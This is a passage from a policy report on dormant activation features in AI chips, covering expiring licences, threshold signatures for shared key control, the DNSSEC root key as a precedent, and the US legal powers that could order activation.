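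Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that licences could come in without any risk of secrets leaking out the same way. This suits the 2024 firmware scheme, because the regulator can sign new licences using a list of device IDs it already has. Petrie's later security blocks have to send out a new random number for every licence, so a diode does not suit them. Attestation also requires sending data out, so someone would have to carry the signed statements out of the building, or an inspector would have to collect them there.

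The owner of a site that relies on deliveries would want all the site's permissions to expire on the same day, so that one visit every 90 days is enough. That conflicts with spreading the expiry dates within each fleet. The regulator could require more frequent visits, or keep a single date and accept that the owner may keep full use of the chips for nearly 90 days after a decision.

Power cuts are a particular problem at remote sites because, in the 2024 scheme, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. These sites therefore need spare licences, which an owner would also want to stockpile. The regulator could allow a few short spare licences and replace them only after seeing proof that they were used.

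### Hospitals and other critical services

A chip that reads medical scans should not stop working because its owner missed an email. The simplest protection is to activate the feature last on chips used by hospitals, emergency services and power grids, and to give those chips permissions that last longer. But many hospitals rent their computing power, so the regulator cannot find the chips they use by looking up hospital addresses. Cloud companies would have to report which chips serve critical customers, and some would be tempted to exaggerate. Limiting how many chips each company can claim for this treatment would reduce the temptation.

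*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic, partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes graded control instead, with a chip normally running at full speed and slowing only when needed. But slowing a chip can be nearly as disruptive. At 1 per cent of normal performance, the level in RAND's licensing scheme, a scan analysis that usually takes two seconds would take more than three minutes. That delay might be tolerable for a routine appointment but not in an emergency department.

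A better fallback would limit what the chip can contribute to. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that stays in force when a licence expires. The ruleset could let a chip do any work as long as the chip belongs to a small cluster with a slow outside connection. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 64 chips would need about 124 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A hospital could therefore keep its servers running with little risk of a frontier training run.

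O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralised training methods to weaken limits on cluster size in particular, because developers could split a training run between clusters that appear separate.

The baseline could also allow specific workloads that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running an approved medical model. If they approved the most popular models, most chips used only to run models might never need a licence. But the approvals would be permanent, and Petrie and colleagues point out that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

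Both versions require a lot from the hardware. *International Security Applications* describes baseline rules as very challenging for early flexHEGs. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the fallback has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the users' cooperation. The fallback must also be strict enough to give the authorities meaningful control but generous enough to be useful to the owner. An early scheme would probably have to settle for reduced speed and a list of exempt chips.

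### Wrongful lockouts

Some chips will stop even though their owners have done nothing wrong. A clock may fail, a clerk may enter the wrong device ID, or a renewal may get lost. Security measures can cause more of these stoppages. *Near-Term Enforcement* proposes that a chip compare several meters to detect tampering and discard its remaining allowance if they disagree. An honest owner with one faulty meter would lose the licence too.

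Shorter permissions make these errors more frequent. If one renewal in a thousand failed, a million chips would have about 4,000 lockouts a year with 90-day permissions and about 52,000 with seven-day permissions. Each lockout might last only minutes if the authoriser could issue a replacement permission quickly. That requires staff on call at all hours and a way to prove a chip's identity when it will not run ordinary software. The root of trust should therefore keep answering attestation requests after the rest of the chip has stopped.

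A short grace period would also help. The chip could warn its operator during the last two weeks of a permission, then run at reduced speed for a week after it expires before stopping. The regulator would have to add that week to its deadline, so the last of the million chips would stop on day 97.

The most serious wrongful lockout would come from political deadlock. If the authorities could not agree on the next set of rules, every permission could run out and every chip could stop. *International Security Applications* proposes letting some of the approving governments extend the current version's life without changing its rules. But a government could also use an extension to evade an activation, by agreeing to stricter firmware in public and secretly signing an extension of the old version for its own data centres. Chips with that extension could not detect that newer rules existed. The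 report suggests attestation of the firmware version as a partial remedy, though a government could still claim to have lost those chips.

### Ending an activation

Switching the feature off again is easier, because the owner wants the command to arrive. The regulator signs a new command with a higher sequence number, and the owner loads it at once. If the feature came as firmware, switching it off or reversing a failed roll-out requires the manufacturer to publish another release with a higher version number, even if that release behaves exactly like the one the chip ran before activation. The manufacturer should therefore have this release tested and signed before activation begins.

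The regulator might never send the command to switch the feature back off, because it has lost interest, has closed, or wants to keep its new power. An end date in the original activation command protects the chip's owner, because the feature switches off on that date unless the regulator signs a new activation.

An end date also gives the owner a reason to make the chip's clock run fast, so that the activation ends early, whereas an owner trying to extend a permission would slow the clock down. If a chip guards only against a slow clock, its owner could move the clock past the end date and return to unrestricted use. One solution would be to require a signed statement of the date from an independent time service before the feature switches off. The owner would want to obtain this statement, and the regulator could not prolong the activation by staying silent.

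After the feature is switched off, the chip should attest that the feature is dormant, so that the owner can prove to customers that no restriction remains. The chip should also erase the meter's totals, unless the regulator's original decision required it to keep them.

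## Sharing control of the activation keys

An activation command must be signed with a private key, which someone has to protect, perhaps for years before anyone uses it. If one office holds the key, a thief who copies it or a corrupt or frightened official there could activate the feature on every chip whose owner loads the command. If the office loses the key or refuses to use it, nobody can activate the feature. Backup copies reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft.

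Expiring permissions reverse the dangers, because the key is normally used to keep chips running. Petrie points out that a thief could issue unlimited licences and bypass the restriction, whereas losing the key would eventually stop every chip. To guard against theft, he recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign. There are three main ways to build one.

### Splitting the power to sign

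Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides one private key into pieces. To let any three of five holders rebuild a key *s*, a dealer takes these steps:

1. Choose two random numbers, *a* and *b*, which define the curve *f(x) = s + ax + bx*<sup>2</sup>.
2. Give the first holder the value *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(5).
3. Destroy *s*, *a* and *b*.

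Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate the key, *s*. If *s* is 7, *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the first three holders receive 12, 21 and 34, and they recover the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

Secret sharing requires no changes to the chip, which still stores one public key and checks one signature. The method is vulnerable during signing, when the holders combine their shares in a machine that briefly contains the whole key. Anyone who controls that machine could copy the key and then sign without the holders. The method is therefore better for protecting a backup of the key than for regular signing.

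The second method gives each holder a separate key and has the chip count signatures. Petrie and Aarne set out the check in a few lines of code. The chip computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through the signatures that came with it. It skips any signer who is not on its list. It also skips any signer it has already counted, because otherwise one holder could sign three times. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key and accepts the firmware once it has enough valid signatures.

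There is no master key to steal, and everyone can see who signed. But the chip has to store the list of public keys and the number of signatures required where the owner cannot alter them. Five conventional 32-byte keys take up only 160 bytes. Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that can withstand quantum computers, but in one standard scheme of that type each public key takes up nearly 2 kilobytes. Five of those would not fit in a few hundred spare fuses. The chip could instead store a 256-bit fingerprint of the list and receive the list itself with each command.

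A threshold signature combines the advantages of both. FROST, the best-known design, dates from 2020, and RFC 9591, a 2024 specification from the Internet Research Task Force, describes it in detail. Each holder has a share of the key, as in Shamir's method, but uses it without revealing it:

1. Three holders each choose secret random numbers and send a coordinator a commitment to them, which fixes the numbers without disclosing them.
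2. The coordinator sends all three the command and the full set of commitments.
3. Each holder reads the command and, if willing, returns a partial signature.
4. The coordinator adds the three parts together to make one ordinary signature.

The addition works because of the form of the signature. Its main part is *z = r + c × s*, where *r* is random and *c* depends on the command. Each holder multiplies their share *s<sub>i</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* (3, −3 and 1 in the example above) and returns

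*z<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> + c × w<sub>i</sub> × s<sub>i</sub>*.

The weighted shares add up to *s*, so the three parts add up to *z*, although nobody has assembled *s*. (This leaves out a second random number that each holder uses to prevent forgeries when several signings run at once.)

| Method | What the chip stores | Where the whole key exists | How to replace a holder |
|---|---|---|---|
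| Secret sharing | One public key | In one machine, at every signing | Issue new shares |
| Several signatures | The holders' keys or a fingerprint of them, and the number required | Nowhere | Change the list on every chip |
| FROST | One public key | Nowhere, unless a dealer creates it | Issue new shares |

FROST has drawbacks too. The finished signature does not show which three holders took part, and a large quantum computer could forge it. Petrie's security blocks check ECDSA signatures, a different type, so they would need either a new circuit or one of the more complicated threshold versions of ECDSA. Even so, FROST is probably the best fit for a dormant feature whose key holders may change several times before anyone activates it, because the holders can change without any change to the chips.

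### Three of five

Suppose that any three of five holders can sign, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by theft, bribery or blackmail. An unauthorised activation requires at least three compromised holders, which has a probability of

*10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012*,

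or about 0.12 per cent. With a single holder it would be 5 per cent. Now suppose that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or being unavailable when a legitimate activation is due. The activation fails if at least three do so, and the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives about 0.86 per cent.

| Signatures required, out of five | Unauthorised activation possible | Legitimate activation fails |
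|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Under these assumptions, three is the only number that keeps both risks below 1 per cent.

The first risk is for one year, but a patient thief can collect shares over many. If nobody changes the shares for six years, the upper end of Epoch AI's range for a chip's lifetime, each one has a 26 per cent chance of being stolen, and the chance that a thief has three rises to 12 per cent. The holders can cut the six-year risk to about 0.7 per cent by refreshing their shares every year. Together they switch to a new random curve that gives the same key, then destroy the old values, so a share stolen before the refresh does not work with one stolen after it. With separate keys on the chip, refreshing would mean sending every chip a new list, which some owners would not install.

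Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Five holders who all keep their shares in the same model of security device could lose them all to one flaw. Holders who answer to the same government are a bigger problem. If three of the holders are a chipmaker, a regulator and a testing laboratory in one country, their government may be able to order all three to sign, depending on its legal powers. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it does, the probability of an unauthorised activation is 5.1 per cent, slightly higher than with one holder. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it orders all three to refuse, a legitimate activation fails 10.8 per cent of the time. The US government's Clipper chip of the 1990s had the same weakness, because two agencies of one government held the halves of each decryption key.

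Moving one of the three holders in the country abroad sharply lowers the probability, to about 0.8 per cent, because the government would then need to compromise one of the three holders it does not control. That is still seven times the original figure. Raising the threshold to four while leaving all three holders in the country would give about 0.5 per cent, but would let the government block every activation by itself. Counting the governments that can compel the holders is a better way to judge a scheme than counting the holders.

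### Who the holders should be

The manufacturer is an obvious candidate to hold a key, because its engineers can tell whether a command will do what it claims. It also has a commercial reason to refuse, since activation would annoy its customers. A regulator can judge whether the legal conditions for activation exist, but it answers to one government. States that buy the chips would probably refuse a command aimed only at them. An international body would be the most neutral holder, but it may not exist when the chips go on sale, and its host country might be able to pressure its staff.

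Control of the keys could be shared among the manufacturer, its home regulator, two buyer states and an international body based in neither side's territory. The home government could then compel only two of the five.

But this arrangement is worthless if the manufacturer alone can sign firmware. The code that counts signatures is itself firmware, so the manufacturer could release a version that does not count them. Nvidia could do this on today's chips. To share control properly, the manufacturer would have to either give up its exclusive right to update that part of the chip or build the check into the silicon. Giving up that right would slow urgent security patches, while a mistake in the silicon could not be fixed after the chip is made.

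FlexHEG's designers expect states to be the main keyholders. In the basic arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a small set of "approvers", each a major state or a group of states, must all sign every rule change, so each has a veto. Smaller states could form a bloc and share one approver's key through a threshold signature.

Vetoes make it hard for one group to use the chips for its own political ends, but they also slow negotiations. With vetoes, the approver most willing to take risks decides how much risk everyone takes, and a larger set of approvers is likely to include a bolder one. At the 10 per cent refusal rate used above, five approvers with vetoes would fail to activate the feature 41 per cent of the time.

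The alternative is voting. Each state could have a different number of votes, and even a large company might negotiate some. *International Security Applications* warns that the majority could then target one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that country uses, or by forcing the leading AI developer to share its technology. A state needs *n − k* + 1 votes to block a decision that requires *k* votes out of *n*. (*International Security Applications* gives *n − k*, which is one too few. In a three-of-five vote, a state with two votes can still lose to the other three.) Major states would probably insist on that many, which would give them a veto in practice. States that cannot predict who will be outvoted might accept fewer, particularly if they worry about one country becoming too powerful.

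### Activating, renewing and deactivating

The three-of-five rule suits a one-off activation command but is risky for renewing permissions. If three of the five holders must sign every quarter's renewals, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, the chance that no renewals go out is 0.86 per cent each quarter, or about 3.4 per cent a year. If that happened, chips would begin to stop working even though nobody had decided to stop them.

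Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need signatures from any one, a majority or all of a group of governments. If one signature is enough, chips stop only when every government refuses to sign, which protects owners well. But anyone who compromises a single key holder can then keep chips running without restrictions. The chance of this is 23 per cent in the table.

The same difficulty affects the extensions that would keep flexHEG chips running through a political deadlock. *International Security Applications* says an extension could require signatures from a majority of approvers or from just one, and the choice affects who can threaten whom. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands. The threat would be worse from a state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could let everyone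 else's chips expire while its own kept working. The paper also presents a case for accepting such threats. If AI development endangers everyone, perhaps it should continue only while all the major states agree. This would be easier to defend if the rule covered only research chips, while chips serving existing models could fall back on limited operation.

The number of holders needed to deactivate a feature should depend on whether it would do more harm to leave the feature on wrongly or to turn it off wrongly. If a licence check is wrongly stopping hospital servers, two signatures may be enough. When any two of five holders can deactivate the feature, legitimate deactivation fails only 0.05 per cent of the time, but a thief has a 2.3 per cent chance of being able to deactivate it. If the feature enforces a treaty limiting dangerous training runs, deactivation should be at least as difficult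 as activation. A compromise would let two holders suspend the feature for a week but require three to deactivate it. The chip would have to limit the number of suspensions, because otherwise the same two holders could repeat them forever.

A delay before a command takes effect gives people time to discover a theft. The chip might wait 14 days, during which two key holders could cancel the command. The delay works best with a public log of commands, because key holders can only cancel a command they know about. Web browsers already use such logs for website certificates and refuse many certificates without proof of publication. A chip could require a receipt from the log showing that the command had been public for 14 days and that nobody had cancelled it. The delay would then be measured by the log's clock, which the chip's owner could not tamper with. The delay adds two weeks to every emergency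 response, on top of the time old permissions take to expire.

A log of published commands does not rule out secret ones. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves that a key holder signed something, but proving that a holder did not sign probably requires evidence from every device containing that holder's key. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers all its signatures, but leaves the details to further research. If a government published signatures 41 and 43, others could ask to see signature 42.

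Petrie also proposes giving each batch of chips its own key. If five million chips were divided evenly among 50 keys, a thief who obtained one key could affect only 100,000 chips, or 2 per cent. This protection disappears if the holders keep all 50 keys in the same safe. Using separate keys is also expensive when the key is part of the chip's wiring, because each new key means changing at least one of the masks that the factory uses to print the circuits.

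A manufacturer should not assign these batches by country, since that would make it easy to activate the feature on only one country's chips. *International Security Applications* recommends giving each customer a random mixture of devices, so that nobody who has sabotaged a batch can buy all of it. This mixing would also make it harder to use a batch key against a particular customer.

### Choosing an authoriser before there is an agreement

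If a chip leaves the factory in 2027 with its authorisers' public keys hardwired, and states reach an agreement in 2031, the keys will belong to the holders the designer picked four years earlier. Some of those holders may have closed or changed sides, and the agreement may include states that nobody consulted. Nobody can cancel a hardwired key if it is stolen. Petrie's off-switch also has hardwired keys, but it avoids the problem of choosing holders before an agreement because it is active from the first day and its authoriser already exists. The basic flexHEG arrangement puts the approvers' public keys into the device during assembly, so a chip sold before the agreement would have this problem.

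Keys installed later can belong to the right parties, but the owner can refuse to load them, and someone else may fill the empty slot first. A root key is a compromise. It would work as follows:

1. The factory hardwires one public key, the root. The root's holders share the private key and keep it offline.
2. Once an agreement exists, they sign a delegation certificate. It names the authorisers' public keys, the number of signatures required, the features they may activate and an expiry date.
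3. The owner loads the certificate, and the chip checks it against the root key.
4. From then on, the chip obeys the named authorisers within the limits of the certificate.

The root key cannot activate anything directly, but its holders could appoint themselves to hold the keys that can. The designer therefore still has to choose people who can be trusted to recognise a genuine agreement, which is a smaller decision than predicting who will run a future one. Since the holders would use the root key very rarely, they could require five signatures out of seven, even though gathering them might take weeks.

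The chip could also burn a fuse after the first delegation and reject any later ones. A root key stolen after that would be useless, but there would be no way to replace authorisers who lost their keys. It would be safer to let the authorisers approve their successors and save the root key for emergencies.

Sharing control of the keys does not make an unwilling owner load the certificate. A licensing feature would still need an expiring permission from the day of sale, so somebody would have to sign renewals before the agreement existed. The holders of the root key could appoint a caretaker to sign them, with a certificate that lets it issue only unrestricted permissions. The caretaker could not write new rules, but it could still stop chips by refusing to renew their permissions.

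Letting updates change the rules for later updates creates a further weakness. Petrie and Aarne want this flexibility so that states can join or leave, but it would also let three of five keyholders sign an update that removes the other two and lowers the threshold to one. Requiring more signatures to change the list of keyholders helps only if no update that needs fewer signatures can rewrite the code protecting that list. Petrie and Aarne's example avoids this problem by requiring a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range, though a supermajority could still change anything.

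The original flexHEG concept would have prevented such abuse by limiting the content of all future updates, but its designers now doubt that early versions can do this. In an example from *International Security Applications*, a buyer might reasonably want to forbid later rules that favour or disadvantage a particular state, but nobody knows how to define that precisely enough for a chip to check. Petrie and colleagues add that even if the technology worked, those with the power to set the rules might choose not to limit themselves. Their 2024 interim report had already listed stolen or deleted keys, and the effects of changing who can vote, as open questions.

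A hardwired root is less ambitious but more feasible. The chip only has to check the form of a certificate, such as its signatures and dates, without interpreting any rules. This protects the list of authorisers if the check is also in hardware, but it cannot make the authorisers' rules fair.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, and each signature depends on a higher one, up to a single root key. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, store the public half of that key, much as a chip would store its authoriser's public key.

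The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) held the first ceremony for creating and using the DNSSEC root zone key on 16 June 2010, with 14 volunteers from the internet community taking part, according to CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010). The private key is kept inside hardware security modules, devices that can destroy their contents if someone tampers with them. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the modules never connect to a network, and that the volunteers attend as witnesses so that the public does not have to trust the operator's word.

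Two thresholds protect the key. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that normal use requires the credentials of three out of seven "crypto officers", while recovering certain master material after a disaster requires five out of seven "recovery key share holders". If each person had a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, the first group would fall short only 0.02 per cent of the time and the second 2.6 per cent. That is a sensible division, because regular signing has to happen on schedule and a recovery can wait. Other people control the safes and the computer system, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) gives separate roles to administrators and to internal and external witnesses. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the ICANN function that manages the root.)

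The officers meet only about four times a year. At each ceremony the root key signs a set of working keys, which then sign the DNS root's records for three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. An AI licensing scheme would also need to delegate routine signing. Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each requires two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for any committee to read. The key holders would instead sign a three-month certificate for an automated system, and anyone who broke into that system could misuse it until the certificate expired.

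Several things have gone wrong, though no theft of the key is known. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Soon afterwards the pandemic forced the volunteers to attend remotely, and a later change of hardware security modules required a new key, according to ICANN. People also leave, and IANA keeps a dozen backups. At least two of the recovery holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* have served since 2010, but others are recent replacements.

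Replacing the root key has been the slowest job, and it is the closest existing parallel to delegating authority to a new authoriser. ICANN postponed the first replacement from October 2017 to October 2018 because too many resolvers did not seem ready. For the second, according to a presentation by the root key's operators to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the old key signs a set of keys that includes the new one, the new key later takes over the signing, and the operator then revokes the old key. The new key appeared in January 2025 and was due to start signing in October 2026, and the old key was due to be revoked in January 2027. Resolvers that follow the automatic process must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. This is a working example of a delay before a command takes effect. ICANN reported before the switch that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers sending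 data had accepted the new key.

AI chips could not copy this process exactly. A resolver is always online and its operator wants the new key, whereas a chip may be in a warehouse or belong to someone who wants to avoid an update. A chip that missed two replacements would need the signatures from both to connect its original key to the current one. If someone had stolen the original key in the meantime, they could sign a false successor, and the chip could not distinguish it from the genuine one. Resolvers can also recover through regular software updates, in which software makers often include the current root key, as IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* notes. Doing the same for AI chips would return control to the manufacturer.

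ICANN is also preparing to change the root's signature algorithm from RSA to ECDSA, as described in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Resolvers can support a new algorithm through software, but a chip that checks signatures with a fixed circuit cannot. A designer who expects a dormant chip to last six years should therefore include a second algorithm, preferably a quantum-resistant one.

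DNSSEC is weaker evidence that rival governments could share a key. The volunteers come from many countries, but both secure sites are in the United States and an American organisation runs them, so one government could in principle seize the equipment. The volunteers' job is also uncontroversial. They confirm that the operator has followed a routine procedure, whereas the holders of an activation key might have to decide whether to slow down another country's data centres.

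The key holders could meet every quarter to sign a harmless statement that the feature is still off. Anyone who had lost a credential would find out within months, and the missing share could be replaced before an emergency. Without these meetings, keys for a dormant feature might go unused for years, and holders might not notice a loss. Suppose activation requires three of five holders to sign, and two have lost their shares. All three of the others would then have to sign, and if each independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, activation would fail 27 per cent of the time.

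## Finding the legal power to order activation

The key holders can make an activation command valid, but only law can oblige the chipmaker and the chip's owner to obey it. American law matters most because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and US export controls still apply to those chips abroad. Congress has passed no law about dormant chip features, so a US government that wanted to activate one today would have to find the power in a statute written for another purpose.

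### Three separate powers

A government running such a scheme needs the legal power to require the feature in new chips, order the maker to activate it in chips already sold, and make owners accept the change. If an agency could only set standards for new chips, data centres would install chips with a feature that nobody had the right to switch on. If the agency could also order the maker to activate it, the maker would publish a signed command, but owners could lawfully ignore it.

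The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) shows how a legislature can separate building a capability from using it. CALEA requires telephone companies to have equipment that can intercept calls, but it does not authorise wiretaps. To intercept a call, the police need a court order or other lawful authority under a different statute, and an employee of the telephone company has to take part before the interception starts. Congress also barred the police from dictating the equipment's design.

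A law on dormant features could copy most of this. But CALEA doesn't show how to bind chip owners. The telephone company owns the switch, and the customer has nothing to install or refuse, whereas the owner of an AI chip is usually the person the measure restricts.

### Export licences

BIS regulates chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It can also attach conditions to the licences it grants. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce US supply and that buyers had strong security and testing in place, according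 to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026). BIS could also make a dormant feature a licence condition.

Exporters would have little ground for complaint, since nobody is entitled to an export licence. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the chip-tracking bill described below, does not count new licence requirements as mandates on business, because the law contains no presumption that BIS will approve an application. This is a budgeting rule, but a court could reason similarly.

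ECRA does not cover a chip that an American company sells to an American data centre. Many exports to allied countries also need no licence, so BIS would have to extend the licence requirement before it could attach a condition.

BIS has less power over chips that have already been sold. ECRA covers exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. None of these happens when a chip stays with the same owner and does the same work. BIS can revise or revoke a licence without notice, but by then the chips may already have been exported. The simplest solution is to have the buyer agree, in the original licence, to load any activation command within, say, 30 days of its publication. A refusal would then breach the licence, and export rules generally prohibit anyone from knowingly servicing goods involved in a violation. If the licence had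 no such condition, BIS could only make activation a condition of the buyer's next licence.

*American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) is a warning to an agency that tries to go further. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered makers of digital television receivers to build in a response to the "broadcast flag", a code in a programme that limited its redistribution. A federal appeals court struck the order down, holding that Congress had given the commission authority over transmission and that the flag took effect only after transmission ended. The order covered only new receivers, so the case did not test whether an agency could reach devices already in people's homes. But an export, like a transmission, is a single event, and a court might ask what authority BIS has over a chip once the export is complete. BIS would have a better answer than the commission had, because ECRA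 expressly covers some later changes.

Under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, a data-centre operator abroad can need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* (UA.News) described a planned version that would apply to sites with computing power equal to about 750 H100s and give existing operators 90 days to obtain licences. If BIS can require a licence for a new use of an installed chip, it can presumably make activation a condition of that licence. ECRA may therefore provide all three powers for this limited group of owners.

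An operator could challenge the rule by pointing to the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill passed by the House that would let Commerce license remote use of controlled chips. The operator could argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if Commerce already had it, although courts give little weight to bills that have not become law.

### Emergency and defence powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies after the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat largely from abroad. The president can then "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, if the property or the person involved is under US jurisdiction. The government relied on IEEPA to keep export controls in force for most of 2001 to 2018, after an earlier export statute lapsed.

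Those words fit an order telling Nvidia to issue a command for chips that foreigners own. They fit less well with an order to a foreign owner whose chips are abroad, since US jurisdiction over that owner is doubtful. They do not cover chips in which no foreigner has an interest, which excludes those in many American data centres.

The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read the statute broadly. In February 2026, it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision did not affect the power to direct the use of property. But three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for measures of great economic and political importance. An order to change how millions of AI chips work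 would probably qualify. An order limited to the chips of a named foreign company would be safer.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence, including orders for services. The government could use it to order an activation release from a chipmaker, as it might order other engineering work. The Act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply, which would help a chipmaker whose customers sued. The Act could also be used to fund development of the feature or to supply the government with chips that contain it. But nothing in the Act obviously allows the government to redesign every chip sold to private buyers, and requiring the maker to deliver a release would not require anyone else to install it.

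### The Apple dispute and the All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the order burdened it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

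In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California relied on the Act to order Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, that the order forced it to express itself in code, and that only Congress could create such a duty. The government withdrew its request after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided the question. Two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drugs case, reasoning that Congress had considered the duties of technology companies in CALEA and elsewhere without imposing this one.

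A dormant feature would weaken Apple's argument about the burden. The maker would already have written and tested the code, and might need only to sign a short command. Building the feature in early makes the maker easier to compel. A chipmaker's lawyers would probably point this out before the company agreed to include the feature.

The Act still could not support a general activation, because a court's order has to serve an existing case. Prosecutors might obtain an order to activate attestation on an accused smuggler's servers, but activating it on a million chips with thousands of innocent owners would require legislation.

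### What the Chip Security Act would authorise

Congress was close to passing a relevant law in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act began as a pair of bills in May 2025. Tom Cotton's Senate version would have required built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer and slower version on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

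Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a revised text for the annual defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether the chip has been diverted to a prohibited destination. The term is broad enough to include inspections and attestations by American companies as well as a location check based on network delay. Commerce could vary the requirement by region and company.

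The requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so the industry's argument about feasibility affects what the law requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Yet Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

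A later part of Huizenga's text matters more for dormant features. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three years, Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use". It *may* then require them in chips at the time of export. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an earlier version said "shall" instead of "may", and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. Since the power is optional and Commerce must use it within two years of an assessment, it could lapse unused. On that reading, the last opportunity would close about seven years after enactment.

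Commerce could probably use this power to require metering circuits in exported chips. Its power to require a licensing feature is more doubtful because of a clause about kill switches in the Chip Security Act. The clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as *directing* Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder" a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This is weaker than the explicit ban described in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under ECRA. A future secretary could therefore claim that the Act neither directs Commerce to require a licensing feature nor prohibits it from doing so. Opponents would answer that, on this reading, the clause would not limit a power that Commerce can choose whether to use. They would have a good chance in court, and the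 words "may hinder" seem to cover even a licensing feature that starts switched off.

Under another clause, the Act cannot be read as requiring a location check that needs physical hardware changes. The clause does not mention other features, so it would not obviously protect a chipmaker from having to add counters. The Act also excludes chips in the United States.

Congress has narrowed the bill in other ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft that mixes old and new wording, lists workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips among the subjects for study. The June 2026 text includes neither. Even if that version became law, Commerce could require some features in exported chips but would have no general power to activate anything in chips already sold.

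The Act's route into law has been the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) carried a report in July that the Senate's version would include the Act and two other chip bills. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate version included all three by 11 November, and the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them. The House had passed a version with nothing comparable.

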